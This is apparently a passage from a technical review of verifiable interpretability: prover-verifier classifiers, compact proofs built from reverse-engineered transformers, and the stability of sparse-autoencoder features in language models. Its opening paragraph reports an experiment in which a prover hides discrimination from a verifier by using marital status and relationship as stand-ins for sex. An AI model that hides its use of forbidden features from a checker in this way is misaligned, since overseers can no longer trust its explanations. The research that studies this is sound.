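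They also tried to make the system hide discrimination. On census data, they trained it to accept only men and penalised Merlin for selecting the feature "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated. With Morgana, Merlin went back to selecting sex, and under a heavier penalty accuracy fell to 45%, which ended the discrimination. But the researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data. When they left these features in, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex, because they really are correlated with it.

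Selecting pixels works badly on larger images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 15.27% on CIFAR-100 and 35.06% on ImageNet with this method. Accuracy rose to 83.32% and 67.04% when the provers instead chose 32 entries from a list of concepts scored by CLIP. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 81.45% and 76.01%. Morgana misled Arthur on fewer than one image in a thousand, but the test used only one trained adversary, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

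Turan and colleagues state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they use the bound as motivation instead of computing it. The precision can't be measured directly with CLIP either, because CLIP's scores are continuous and practically never repeat. The explanation also starts from CLIP's concept scores and doesn't cover how CLIP arrived at them.

### Proofs from reverse-engineered networks

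Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such an analysis into guarantees for trained networks. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies the numbers it attends to. For the input 20, 50, 49, 7, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49.

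Running a network on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Because attention computes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that a network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three distinct numbers. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%. A proof that uses the full explanation of how the network works takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

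The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small parts of the weights, and a proof must cover the worst way these could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several multiplied matrices separately, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee vacuous. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of many layers fails for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

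*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition and other group operations. People still had to write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and adds provable guarantees. But no fast method can always find nearly the smallest circuit. This follows from the theorems of Wäldchen and colleagues, which apply because the smallest circuit that preserves the output is the smallest δ-relevant set when the removable parts are units that only copy the inputs and removing a unit means randomising it.

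### Large language models

Researchers usually explain large language models through a substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a short list of active features, each with a label like "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these lists are in five families of small open models. When they replaced one word of a sentence with the dictionary synonym that did the most damage, the overlap between the original and new lists corresponded to about 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features, depending on the model and the type of substitute. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap corresponded to about 5 to 14.

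Part of this instability comes from the language models themselves. The single-word changes altered GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases, and dictionary synonyms don't always mean the same thing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound how far the substitute's output can differ from the activity it replaces. For GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers, and they think it became too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the guaranteed maximum difference by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording.

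These proofs cover one layer at a time, and only a region around the activity observed in that layer, because verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead bounds the attention inside pretrained transformers for every input in a small neighbourhood. This can extend a finding about a mechanism from one input to nearby inputs, but not to all text.
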